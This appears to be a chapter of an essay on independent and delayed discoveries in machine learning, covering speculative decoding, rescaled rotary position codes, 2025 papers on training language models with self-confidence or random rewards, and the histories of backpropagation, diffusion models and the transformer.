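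Both groups cite *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, 2018), in which a model guesses several tokens and then checks them in one pass. The guesses came from extra layers that had to be trained and added to the large model, and the program kept a guess only if it was the large model's top choice. In March 2022, *Speculative Decoding* (Xia, Ge and colleagues) introduced a separate draft model. The paper also relaxed the check to accept any guess that scored close to the top choice, so the text could differ from what the large model would have produced.

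| Work | Source of the guesses | Guesses the program keeps | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern and colleagues | Extra layers on the large model | The top choice only | About 2 times |
| Xia and colleagues | A separate model trained to draft | Any close to the top choice | About 5 times |
| Leviathan and colleagues | An existing smaller model | Each with probability min(1, p/q) | Up to 3.4 times |
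| Chen and colleagues at DeepMind | A smaller model trained for the purpose | Each with probability min(1, p/q) | Up to 2.5 times |

The speeds are not directly comparable because Xia's group used a small translation model and measured against beam search, a slower way of choosing text.

The method is now widely used, including by Google for the AI summaries in its search results. *SpecForge* (2026), which introduces software for training draft models, describes speculative decoding as the leading remedy for the memory bottleneck and credits Xia's group alongside the other two. Apple's *Mirror Speculative Decoding* reports speed-ups of 2.8 to 5.8 times on models with 14 to 66 billion parameters.

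### Two teams with one parent company

The Google and DeepMind papers present the same general method and the same exact rule, with the letters p and q swapped. Chen and colleagues write that they worked "concurrently and independently" and that the core idea is the same. They claim only incremental improvements and a closer focus on models spread over many chips.

The identical formulas are weak evidence of copying, because anyone who wanted to leave the output distribution unchanged and accept as many guesses as possible would have ended up with the same rule. The draft model proposes token x with probability q(x), and the output must contain x with probability p(x), so x can be drafted and accepted with probability at most the smaller of the two. The published rule reaches that limit for every token. Keeping the output distribution unchanged then determines how to draw a replacement when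 a guess is rejected.

The groups' independence is harder to establish. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, Alphabet, and both papers thank Blake Hechtman for help with XLA, the software that prepares models for Google's chips. Hechtman or another colleague could have mentioned one project to the other team. The roughly two months between the preprints might also have been enough to train a small draft model and run the tests. But the DeepMind paper's list of contributions credits the acceptance rule to John Jumper, who also led the AlphaFold work on protein structure. A group that had taken the rule from Google would be unlikely to have credited it to a colleague. The two teams probably found the rule independently, but because they had the same owner, they are weaker evidence that an unconnected researcher would have found it.

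Xia's group, at Peking University and Microsoft, had no connection to Google's and published the general method eight months earlier. They called it "speculative decoding" in a conference submission that was public from September 2022. Leviathan and colleagues do not cite them. The shared name is not a sign of copying, since both groups took it from speculative execution, in which a processor starts a task whose result may not be needed. But nobody outside Alphabet is known to have found the exact rule before Google published it.

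No single release prompted these groups' work. The draft-and-check method had been public since 2018, and Xia and colleagues complain that it lay "dormant for years". Low demand probably explains much of the delay. Stern's group worked on translation, where users want one good version and the models were small. An exact rule for random sampling became much more useful once people were using models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters to write open-ended text.

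### Stretching the position codes

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can handle at once. Meta's LLaMA models had a limit of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. This limit comes largely from how the model represents word order.

For each pair of tokens, a transformer computes an attention score, which determines how much the earlier token affects the processing of the later one. The scores have to depend on position, or "dog bites man" would look the same as "man bites dog". LLaMA uses rotary position codes. These treat the list of numbers that represents a token as a set of pairs and turn each pair, like the hand of a clock, through an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest hand turns 57 degrees per token, and the slowest needs more than 50,000 tokens for a full turn. Since both tokens' hands turn at the same speeds, the score depends only on the distance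 s between them, as a sum of waves:

a(s) = Σ c_j cos(sθ_j + φ_j)

Here θ_j is the speed of hand j, and the sizes c_j and shifts φ_j depend on the two tokens.

Training keeps this sum of waves within reasonable limits only at the distances that occur in training. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, fitted such a sum to random points. It stayed roughly between −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048 but could exceed 8,000 further out. LLaMA breaks down in the same way. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose from 7.2 on texts of 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 on texts twice as long.

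The remedy is to rescale the positions. If L is the old limit and L′ the new one, the program replaces position m with

m × L/L′.

To let a model trained on 2,048 tokens read 8,192, position interpolation divides every position by four, so token 6,001 gets position 1,500.25. The model wasn't trained on fractional positions, but the waves that encode position are smooth, so the attention score there must be close to the scores at 1,500 and 1,501. The Meta group proved an upper bound on the difference that is about 600 times smaller than an earlier bound on scores at untrained distances. Both bounds describe worst cases, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

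Dividing the positions by four, with no further training, gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA a perplexity of 16 on texts of 8,192 tokens. Fine-tuning for 200 steps lowered this to 7.1. The group also tested the distance at which the model could find a five-digit number hidden in a long text. Fine-tuning on long texts without rescaling the positions had extended this distance only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after 10,000 steps. With rescaling, 200 steps were enough for a window of 32,768 tokens.

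The rescaled positions are closer together, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, stretching the window to 32,768 tokens lowered the small model's score from 76.1 to 64.7 per cent.

### A hobbyist and a laboratory

The hobbyist, who goes by kaiokendev, reached 8,192 tokens by trial and error. After several published remedies had failed, a talk by the researcher Ofir Press suggested that models memorise particular positions instead of learning distances. Kaiokendev restarted the position count after 2,048, and LLaMA's text stayed coherent well past its usual limit. Giving each block of neighbouring tokens the same position worked better still. Kaiokendev then simply multiplied the positions by a quarter, which took one line of code.

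Kaiokendev published just before Meta did. Chen and colleagues at Meta report that they learned of "a concurrent blogpost" right before they released their paper. By then, people on Reddit and GitHub had already adopted the trick. Kaiokendev learned of Meta's paper on 27 June and was also surprised. The blog post may have hurried Meta's release, but the group could not have done the work in response to it, because the paper covers models from 7 to 65 billion parameters and the larger runs used 128 high-end graphics processors (GPUs).

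This pair is better evidence of independent discovery than the Google and DeepMind papers. The two sides had different employers and reached an identical formula by different routes, and each describes the other's work as concurrent. Meta's paper adds theory, larger models and longer windows, so the blog post was more replaceable than the paper.

A third group may also have found the method. On 29 June, LMSYS's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023) introduced LongChat, a version of LLaMA whose training began with "condensing rotary embeddings". Kaiokendev's trick was already circulating by then, and without evidence of when LMSYS started, we can't rule out that it borrowed the trick.

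LLaMA seems to have prompted both discoveries, which came about four months after its release in February 2023. But the idea could have been tried earlier. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, whom the Meta group credits, had already interpolated a different kind of position code to let an image model handle higher resolutions. In June 2021, the volunteer group EleutherAI released GPT-J, a language model with rotary codes and the same 2,048-token limit. No one is known to have rescaled the positions of such a model until two years later.

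Later methods refined the rescaling. *YaRN* (2023) starts from Meta's formula. *LongRoPE2* uses a more elaborate version to extend a LLaMA 3 model's context window to about 128,000 tokens while keeping over 97 per cent of its performance on short texts.

### Cheap tests and open weights

Both problems were obvious to anyone who used a language model, because answers were slow to appear and long documents did not fit in the context window. Many capable people therefore had a reason to look for solutions. The solutions were also short. The proof of the acceptance rule takes a few lines, and rescaling takes one multiplication.

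Testing them also took little compute. Google's group used existing models and measured the speed on a single chip. Rescaling gives a clear improvement even before fine-tuning, and hobbyists could then fine-tune with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In *Difference between this and 8k version?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users compared add-ons trained for 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. On texts of 16,000 tokens, the 8,000-token add-on had a perplexity of 11.4 and the 16,000-token one had 9.4. One user immediately asked about training for 32,000 or 64,000. When a test takes this little compute, people can make many failed attempts, as kaiokendev did.

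Open weights let an amateur, Kaiokendev, compete on longer context windows. The AI Dungeon players, who also had an idea before the laboratories did, needed only to type a prompt. Kaiokendev had to change the model's position codes, which required LLaMA's code and weights. Meta had offered these to researchers, and they soon circulated publicly. If LLaMA had stayed inside Meta, almost nobody but its staff could have tried rescaling on it.

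These conditions raise the discovery rate but do not guarantee a quick discovery. Google had released the T5 models by 2020, so an outsider with access to a suitable chip could have run the Google group's experiment two years before they did. Anyone could also have tried rescaling on GPT-J from 2021 onward. A test that takes little compute shortens the time between having an idea and showing it works, but someone still has to think of the idea. As with flow matching, the short gaps come from a period when many more people were looking.

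## Training models on their own confidence: a burst of papers in 2025

In April and May 2025, six papers reported that a language model gets better at mathematics when training rewards it for consistent or confident answers, without checking whether they are correct. Several of the groups had no apparent connection, which looks like strong evidence that any one of the papers was replaceable. But the main results all came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and a seventh paper found that some of these models improve almost as much when the rewards are random.

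### Rewards without an answer key

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems with known answers, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model trained this way using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

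*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the model's most common answer in place of the correct one. Attempts that give that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed EMPO, which rewards each attempt by the fraction of attempts that gave the same answer. The table applies both methods to a model that has answered one question eight times.

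| Answer | Times given | TTRL reward | TTRL advantage | EMPO reward | EMPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.625 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.25 | −1.07 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.125 | −1.68 |

The advantages in TTRL and EMPO are similar, and they would be identical if the model had given only two different answers, one more often than the other. The methods differ more in their choice of questions. TTRL trains the model on the same questions later used to test it, but without their answers. EMPO uses separate questions and skips those on which the model's answers vary too much or too little.

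Three other groups rewarded confidence in each token. If p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j, the entropy

H = −Σ p_j log p_j

is zero when the model is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, and Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, both rewarded low entropy. Agarwal's group called the method EM-RL and Prabhudesai's called it RENT. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards "self-certainty":

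−(1/V) Σ log(V p_j),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This is the KL divergence between equal probabilities and the model's own, and log V − H is the same divergence with the two swapped. With two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33 and a self-certainty of 0.51. Equal probabilities give 0.69 and 0.

All of these rewards depend on a correlation between correctness and agreement or confidence. Zuo's group found that the vote can work even when it usually picks a wrong answer. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the majority answer was correct only 37 per cent of the time at first, but 92 per cent of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have given. The model's mistakes were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0. *Tool Verification for Test-Time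 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the method fails when many attempts make the same mistake, because training then makes that mistake more common. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a small sample of attempts can also cause errors by missing the answer the model would give most often.

### Six papers in two months

| Method | Public in 2025 | Group | Model | Main result |
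| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMPO | Early April | Tianjin University, Tencent | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five mathematics tests rose from 30.7 to 48.1 per cent |
| TTRL | Late April | Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent |
| EM-RL | 21 May | University of Illinois | Qwen 7B | Equal to or better than training on 60,000 labelled examples |
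| Intuitor | Late May | Berkeley, Yale | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 rose from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent |
| RENT | Late May | Carnegie Mellon University | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 rose from 11.0 to 27.0 per cent |

Two of the groups also trained the same model with correct answers for comparison. The resulting scores were 46.8 per cent on EMPO's five tests, slightly below EMPO's, and 63.6 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, slightly above Intuitor's.

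The sixth paper, *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), lowered the entropy directly, using one unlabelled question and about ten training steps. It came out within ten days of Agarwal's paper, but it is a follower paper. It cites an April paper by Yiping Wang and colleagues as a main inspiration. Wang's group had noticed that an entropy term alone could raise a model's scores, and left the analysis to others.

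EMPO and TTRL are the best candidates for twin papers. They appeared about two weeks apart with nearly the same reward, and each group describes the other's work as concurrent. Four of EMPO's five authors had published a method in October 2024 that adapts models to new data by lowering their entropy, so they had earlier work of their own to build on. Zhao's group likewise took self-certainty from earlier work on choosing the best of several answers. RENT and EM-RL share a reward and came out about a week apart, which is little time to test a method on six models. EM-RL is less clearly independent of TTRL, because Lifan Yuan is an author of both Agarwal's EM-RL paper and a June revision of TTRL.

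The word "concurrent" is used loosely here too. Zhao and colleagues call TTRL, EMPO and EM-RL concurrent, but they also tested a reward that they say follows TTRL. Prabhudesai's group calls Intuitor concurrent, but they ran its published code for their comparison.

R1 was the clearest shared trigger. Zhang and colleagues say that its success inspired them, and Zhao's group chose GRPO because of R1 and the many open projects that had adopted it. Both groups built on Open-R1, a public reproduction of R1's training that the company Hugging Face started in January 2025. With such code available, a researcher could try a new reward by rewriting one short function, which takes about a dozen lines in TTRL.

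The first of these papers appeared less than three months after R1, but the ideas behind them were much older. Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio had trained classifiers to have low entropy on unlabelled data in 2004. Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on its own majority answers in 2022, and in November 2024 Archiki Prasad and colleagues used agreement between answers to create preference pairs. R1 added a reason to try the idea with this kind of reinforcement learning, along with convenient code.

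### Random rewards

On 27 May 2025, in the same week as several of these papers, a group mostly from the University of Washington released a control experiment, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training in mathematics, using five rewards. The first was the usual reward for correct answers. The second was for answers that matched a majority vote taken before training. The third was for any response that put an answer in a box, the format specified in the model's instructions. The fourth used only questions on which the majority vote was wrong, and rewarded only that wrong answer. The fifth was decided by coin toss, whatever the response. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

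| Reward for | Gain in points | Score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority answer | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| Wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2 |

Rewarding wrong answers or giving rewards at random nearly always left scores flat or lowered them on Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. Shao's group also reran TTRL on ten models and found strong gains on Qwen but often none elsewhere. This conflicts with the results of Zuo and colleagues, who had raised a Llama model from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500 and a Mistral model from 40.8 to 51.0. Zuo's group warns that TTRL is sensitive to its settings, which may explain the difference.

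Qwen's gains seem to come from a habit the model already had of writing Python code in its answers. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in 65 per cent of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. The answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and those without it 28.0 per cent. Training on coin tosses raised the share with code to over 95 per cent. The group then took the model without this training and made it begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, while the same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

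Random rewards contain no information, so it is surprising that training on them pushes a model in any consistent direction. The likely cause is clipping, a part of GRPO that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a fixed proportion, often 20 per cent, in one round of updates. At 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, but a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit because no probability exceeds 1. Random rewards can therefore strengthen common behaviours more than rare ones, and one of this model's common behaviours, writing code, helps it answer correctly. When Shao's group switched clipping off, the consistent gain disappeared, though individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

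Nathan Lambert, a coauthor, points out in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Interconnects) that academic experiments of this kind use far less computing power than the leading laboratories do. Training at the laboratories' scale may teach a model new skills, even if small experiments mostly bring out skills it already has.

### How much of the gain was real

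Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers from that spring, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most of them had understated how good the models were before training. The papers' own figures support this argument. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 46.7 per cent on MATH problems in Zuo's main experiment, 49.4 in Shao's and 64.8 in Zhang's. If training mainly teaches a model to handle a particular test's format, a better prompt could do the same without training.

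The Python prompt, which scores 64.4 per cent, gives a stricter baseline. Against it, the gain from training on correct answers shrinks to 14.1 points and the gain from coin tosses to 6.4, while the model rewarded for boxed answers scores 1.2 points below the prompt. These differences are only a rough guide, because a better prompt might also have raised the trained models' scores. But EMPO started from a high baseline and still rose to 78.0 per cent, so a poor test is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

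Prabhudesai and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between confidence rewards and random ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each kind of reward and averaged the results over five tests. Before this training, the model scored 50.2 per cent. Random rewards raised this to 52.8, self-certainty to 55.5, majority voting to 55.9 and low entropy to 57.7. Rewarding confidence therefore seems to add a few points more than random rewards do, although much of the lead for low entropy comes from the 30 AIME problems. Their method also raised a Mistral model from 38.1 to 49.2 per cent on GSM8K, while rewarding the right format raised it only to 39.3.

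Some of the improvement on Qwen may come from memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to test questions that had leaked into the models' training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect of misleading rewards to memorisation shortcuts in particular layers. Shao's results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, fit this account. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

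Leaked questions probably don't explain everything. The one-shot team later trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data cleaned of test questions, and *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* still reports substantial gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) also finds that misleading rewards can help models without leaked data, but concludes that lowering entropy is not enough by itself. The two papers disagree about whether confidence alone improves a model, and testing both methods on the same clean model would help settle the question.

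Even the gains that survive may not reflect new abilities. Zhang's group let the models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The model trained with EMPO did better than the untrained one when both had a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained model caught up and sometimes did better. Training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

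### Shared tools and shared findings

Merton noted that independent groups can make the same mistake, and shared tools make this more likely. The groups of 2025 worked in different cities and often had their own reasons for trying the idea, but they trained the same few models with the same algorithm and tested them on overlapping sets of problems. If a model improves under almost any reward, each group will find that its own reward works. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence about language models in general than it would seem from the number of papers. The same concern applies when AI systems built on one underlying model make the same discovery.

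A gain on Qwen could prove little about the value of training for confidence, because the opposite reward also raised scores. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, examined a result from the April paper that had inspired the one-shot method. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to be less certain, with no other reward, had raised its MATH-500 score by about 25 points. A researcher who tried only one direction could easily have credited the gain to that change in confidence.

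The papers were still highly replaceable. Without EMPO, the field would have had TTRL about two weeks later, and without either it would have had the confidence rewards by the end of May. The control experiment was less replaceable. It needed the same public code and an even simpler reward, but no other group is known to have published it that spring, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* credits Shao's group with showing the effect first. More people had a reason to look for a reward that worked than to check whether a meaningless one would work as well.

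The same caution applies to on-policy self-distillation, a method from 2026. One copy of a model answers a question, while a second copy is also given extra information, such as a worked solution. Training then moves the first copy's token probabilities towards the second's, as *VASPO* (2026) explains. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists versions in which the extra information is demonstrations, feedback or a solution chosen by majority vote. As with the variants of DPO, these similar methods may have been discovered independently or may have built on one another, and only their authors' earlier work and contacts could show which.

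## Ideas that waited: backpropagation, diffusion models and the transformer

In most of the earlier cases, separate groups published within weeks or months of each other, but some of the most important ideas in deep learning took much longer to appear or to catch on. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains nearly all neural networks, was in print in 1970, but most neural network researchers took it up only after 1986. Diffusion models took five years to produce good pictures. No other group is known to have independently invented the transformer around the same time.

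### How backpropagation works

To improve a network, a program needs to calculate how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million runs for a million weights. Backpropagation does the calculation for every weight with one run forwards and one pass backwards. Suppose a network has an input of 2 and two weights. The input is multiplied by the first weight, 3, to give a hidden value of 6, which is multiplied by the second weight, 0.5, to give an output of 3. If the correct output is 5, the error (half the squared difference) is 2, and its slope with respect to the output is 3 − 5 = −2. Multiplying this by the hidden value gives −12, the slope for the second weight. For the first weight, the program multiplies the −2 by the second weight to get −1, then by the input to get −2. Both slopes are negative,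 so training raises both weights. In a deeper network, the program works backwards in the same way, using each layer's result to calculate the result for the layer before it.

Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. If a unit jumps from 0 to 1, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the backward calculation gives no information about how to change the weights that feed it.

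### Sixteen years from a thesis to *Nature*

Control engineers were using calculations related to backpropagation in the early 1960s. In *Who invented backpropagation?*, Schmidhuber (2014) credits the first explicit and efficient version for arbitrary networks to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis. Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors build up in long computations and did not mention neural networks. The thesis was in Finnish, and according to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s.

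Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out backpropagation around 1971 while trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. His committee doubted that it would work. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, declined to support it because biologists held that a neuron sends only 0s and 1s. When Werbos wrote up a simpler version, the committee called it too trivial for a Harvard thesis. It finally accepted a 1974 thesis that used the method to forecast political change. Werbos published an application to neural networks in 1982.

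That same year the psychologist David Rumelhart, without knowing of Werbos, rediscovered the method by extending a rule for training a single layer. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked with Rumelhart, objected that training would get stuck at settings that no small change could improve. He preferred another kind of network, the Boltzmann machine, and returned to backpropagation only after more than a year of disappointing results. None of his students volunteered to program it, so Hinton did it over a weekend.

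Three versions then came out in 1985. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams released theirs in September as a technical report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985). The book chapter *Learning Internal Representations* credits David Parker with independently deriving a similar rule and says that Yann LeCun had studied a roughly similar one. In Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), LeCun recalls describing the work to Hinton's collaborator Terry Sejnowski at a 1985 workshop. Sejnowski then told Hinton about a "kid in France" working on the same things. A short article in *Nature* made the method popular the next year (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, 1986).

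By 1985, backpropagation was about to appear anyway. Three sources for it appeared within a year, and without Rumelhart, neural network researchers could have learned the method from Werbos, Parker or LeCun. But looking only at 1985 hides the long delay before it. The method was already in Linnainmaa's thesis in 1970, and the field took about 16 years to start using it.

### Why nobody used it sooner

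Minsky said in a 1991 interview that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. This can explain why nobody trained large networks, but small ones were feasible. Hinton's first test had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, or about 60 adjustable numbers. At six operations per number for each of eight examples, a round of training takes roughly 3,000 operations. A machine doing 100,000 operations a second could run 1,000 rounds in half a minute. Even the 100,000 repetitions that Minsky complained were typical would have taken under an hour.

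The mistaken assumption that a neuron's output had to be a sharp step probably mattered more. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained single-layer networks in the early 1960s by following the slope of the error, then tried for years to train two layers. Widrow later said that they "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Their units had sharp steps, and Widrow recalled that nobody then knew that smooth ones were needed. The essay on the backstory ranks this assumption as the second most likely explanation for the delay, after bad luck.

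This fits poorly with Merton's account of inevitability. The chain rule, which the backward calculation uses, dates from 1676, and capable researchers in the 1960s had computers and badly wanted the result. Merton could reply that the necessary knowledge had not accumulated until researchers understood smooth units. But if a missing insight always counts as missing knowledge, we cannot use the theory to predict when an idea is ready to be discovered.

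### The priority dispute

The argument over credit became public again after Hinton received the 2019 Honda Prize. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that Schmidhuber accused the organisers of crediting Hinton with other people's inventions, and said that Hinton's most visible papers had omitted essential earlier work. Hinton replied on Reddit that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had, and that he and his co-authors had not known the history when they first published. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and said that this made it popular.

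The two largely agree about who came first. Schmidhuber's strongest point is that people who reinvent a method should say so once they learn of the original, and he argues that several authors failed to do this even in later surveys. He also disputes part of Hinton's claim, because in the late 1960s Shun'ichi Amari had trained a multilayer network by a more general form of gradient descent and obtained useful internal representations. Rumelhart conceded in a 1995 interview that the group might have done "better scholarship", but said nobody had done much with the earlier versions. Both positions are reasonable if priority goes to the first discoverer and credit for the method's influence goes to those who persuaded others to use it.

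### Diffusion models: five years from method to pictures

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that turns an image into noise in many small steps. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues took the idea from physics, where similar mathematics describes ink spreading through water.

They judged the method mainly by likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to images it has not seen. On artificial pictures of overlapping circles, it scored 1.49 bits per pixel, beating the previous best model's 1.24. On handwritten digits it scored 317 bits, close to the 325 scored by a generative adversarial network (GAN), the kind of generator that then attracted the most interest. The samples looked less impressive. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein remembers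 squinting at a coloured blob and thinking it looked like a truck. The method was also slow, and he doubts people at the time found it exciting.

In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser Stefano Ermon trained a network to estimate the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Following that direction in small steps also turns noise into pictures. Song didn't know of diffusion models until Sohl-Dickstein emailed to point out the connection. Sohl-Dickstein had also been at Stanford when he published, but the two did not know each other. Song had arrived at a closely related method about four years after the original, without knowing of it. As with Cavendish's papers, this makes the delay a better guide to the expected delay than the gap between two groups in a race.

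Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, combined the two lines of work. They mixed an image x with noise ε,

x_t = √a x + √(1 − a) ε,

where *a* falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 steps, and trained a network to predict the noise. The full objective, derived from likelihood, multiplies the squared error at each step by a weight. With their settings, the second step, where the image is almost clean, has about 27 times the weight of the last. Ho and colleagues simply dropped the weights, so that the network concentrated on harder cases. The table compares image quality on CIFAR-10 by FID, where lower is better.

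| Model | FID |
| --- | --- |
| Song and Ermon's 2019 model | 25.32 |
| Ho and colleagues, full objective | 13.51 |
| Ho and colleagues, without the weights | 3.17 |
| StyleGAN2 with ADA, a leading GAN | 3.26 |

Predicting the noise did not help by itself. With the full objective, a network that predicted the average of the slightly cleaner image scored 13.22. But when the group removed the weights from that network's training objective, training became unstable. Someone who tried either change alone would have had little reason to continue.

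The basic idea of diffusion models had been public since 2015, and Sohl-Dickstein's group had released code. A lack of computing power is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay with small pictures, because the 2015 group had already trained on CIFAR-10, and Ho's group chose 1,000 steps to match earlier work. But some of the engineering was new. Ho's network used self-attention and the position codes of the transformer, which appeared in 2017.

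Researchers may also have missed the improvement because of the measure they used. Dropping the weights made the pictures much better but the likelihood slightly worse, at 3.75 bits per dimension instead of 3.70 (lower is better). A researcher who judged models by likelihood would have rejected the change. Jonathan Ho told Quanta Magazine that he needed "great-looking samples" to get the field's attention and was convinced that this was the most important thing he could do. The five years therefore seem to have been spent mostly on engineering that few people thought worth doing, with some help from components invented in the meantime.

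Song and Ermon's method would still have existed in 2019 without the 2015 paper. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) cites both Song and Ermon's 2020 work and Ho's for producing high-quality images. Modern image generators could probably have been developed without the 2015 paper. The same line of research led to flow matching, which Lai, Song and colleagues describe as the same recipe with a different prediction target in *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models*.

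### The transformer: no known twin

Before 2017, most translation programs used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a summary forward. These networks were slow to train because each step depended on the result of the one before. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which let the program refer back to every word of the original while writing the translation, but they kept the recurrent network.

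On 12 June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, mostly at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. It removes recurrence and lets every word attend directly to the others, so training can process all the words at once. For each word the network computes a query q, and for every word i a key k_i and a value v_i. The output is

Σ w_i v_i, where w_i is proportional to e^(q · k_i/√d),

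the weights sum to one, and *d* is the length of the keys. The transformer repeats this with several sets of queries, keys and values at once.

The closest earlier designs each had some of these parts. In June 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google used attention without recurrence to compare pairs of sentences, but their basic model ignored word order and could not write text. DeepMind's ByteNet, from October 2016, had no attention. It processed all the words of a sentence in parallel using convolutions, which combine neighbouring words. Facebook's ConvS2S, from May 2017, had convolutions, attention between the original and the translation, and position codes. The transformer appeared only five weeks later. Its largest version scored 28.4 on a standard English–German translation test, compared with 25.2 for a single ConvS2S model.

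A much older relative is the "fast weight" network that Schmidhuber described in March 1991. One network writes temporary weights into another by adding up products of values and keys. Reading this memory with a query gives

(Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q = Σ (k_i · q) v_i,

which is attention without the exponential and the normalisation. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) draws this connection in its title, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) extends it to neurobiology. The essay *Five Months in Munich* argues that the 2017 paper still made a separate contribution, a combination of attention, position information, normalisation, training recipe and hardware-friendly calculations that worked on real text. The algebra supports both claims. The central operation was 26 years old, but a shared operation does not make the two designs twins.

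The transformer would probably have come soon anyway. Large companies wanted faster translation, and recurrence was an obvious bottleneck. Facebook had already replaced it with convolutions in ConvS2S, and Parikh's group had shown that attention could be useful on its own. Replacing ConvS2S's convolutions with attention would have produced something close to a transformer.

One argument for a longer delay is that many groups used attention for nearly three years after 2014 and, as far as is known, none built a translator entirely from it. The 2017 design also needed several parts to work together. As with Ho's two changes, a group that tried only some of them might have seen poor results and stopped. No independent version is known from the following months either. In September 2017 Tao Shen and colleagues posted a network for understanding sentences that used attention without recurrence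 or convolution, but they cited Vaswani's paper, so it is not clear evidence of independent discovery. The transformer's quick success may have forestalled other attempts, so the lack of a later independent version is hard to interpret.

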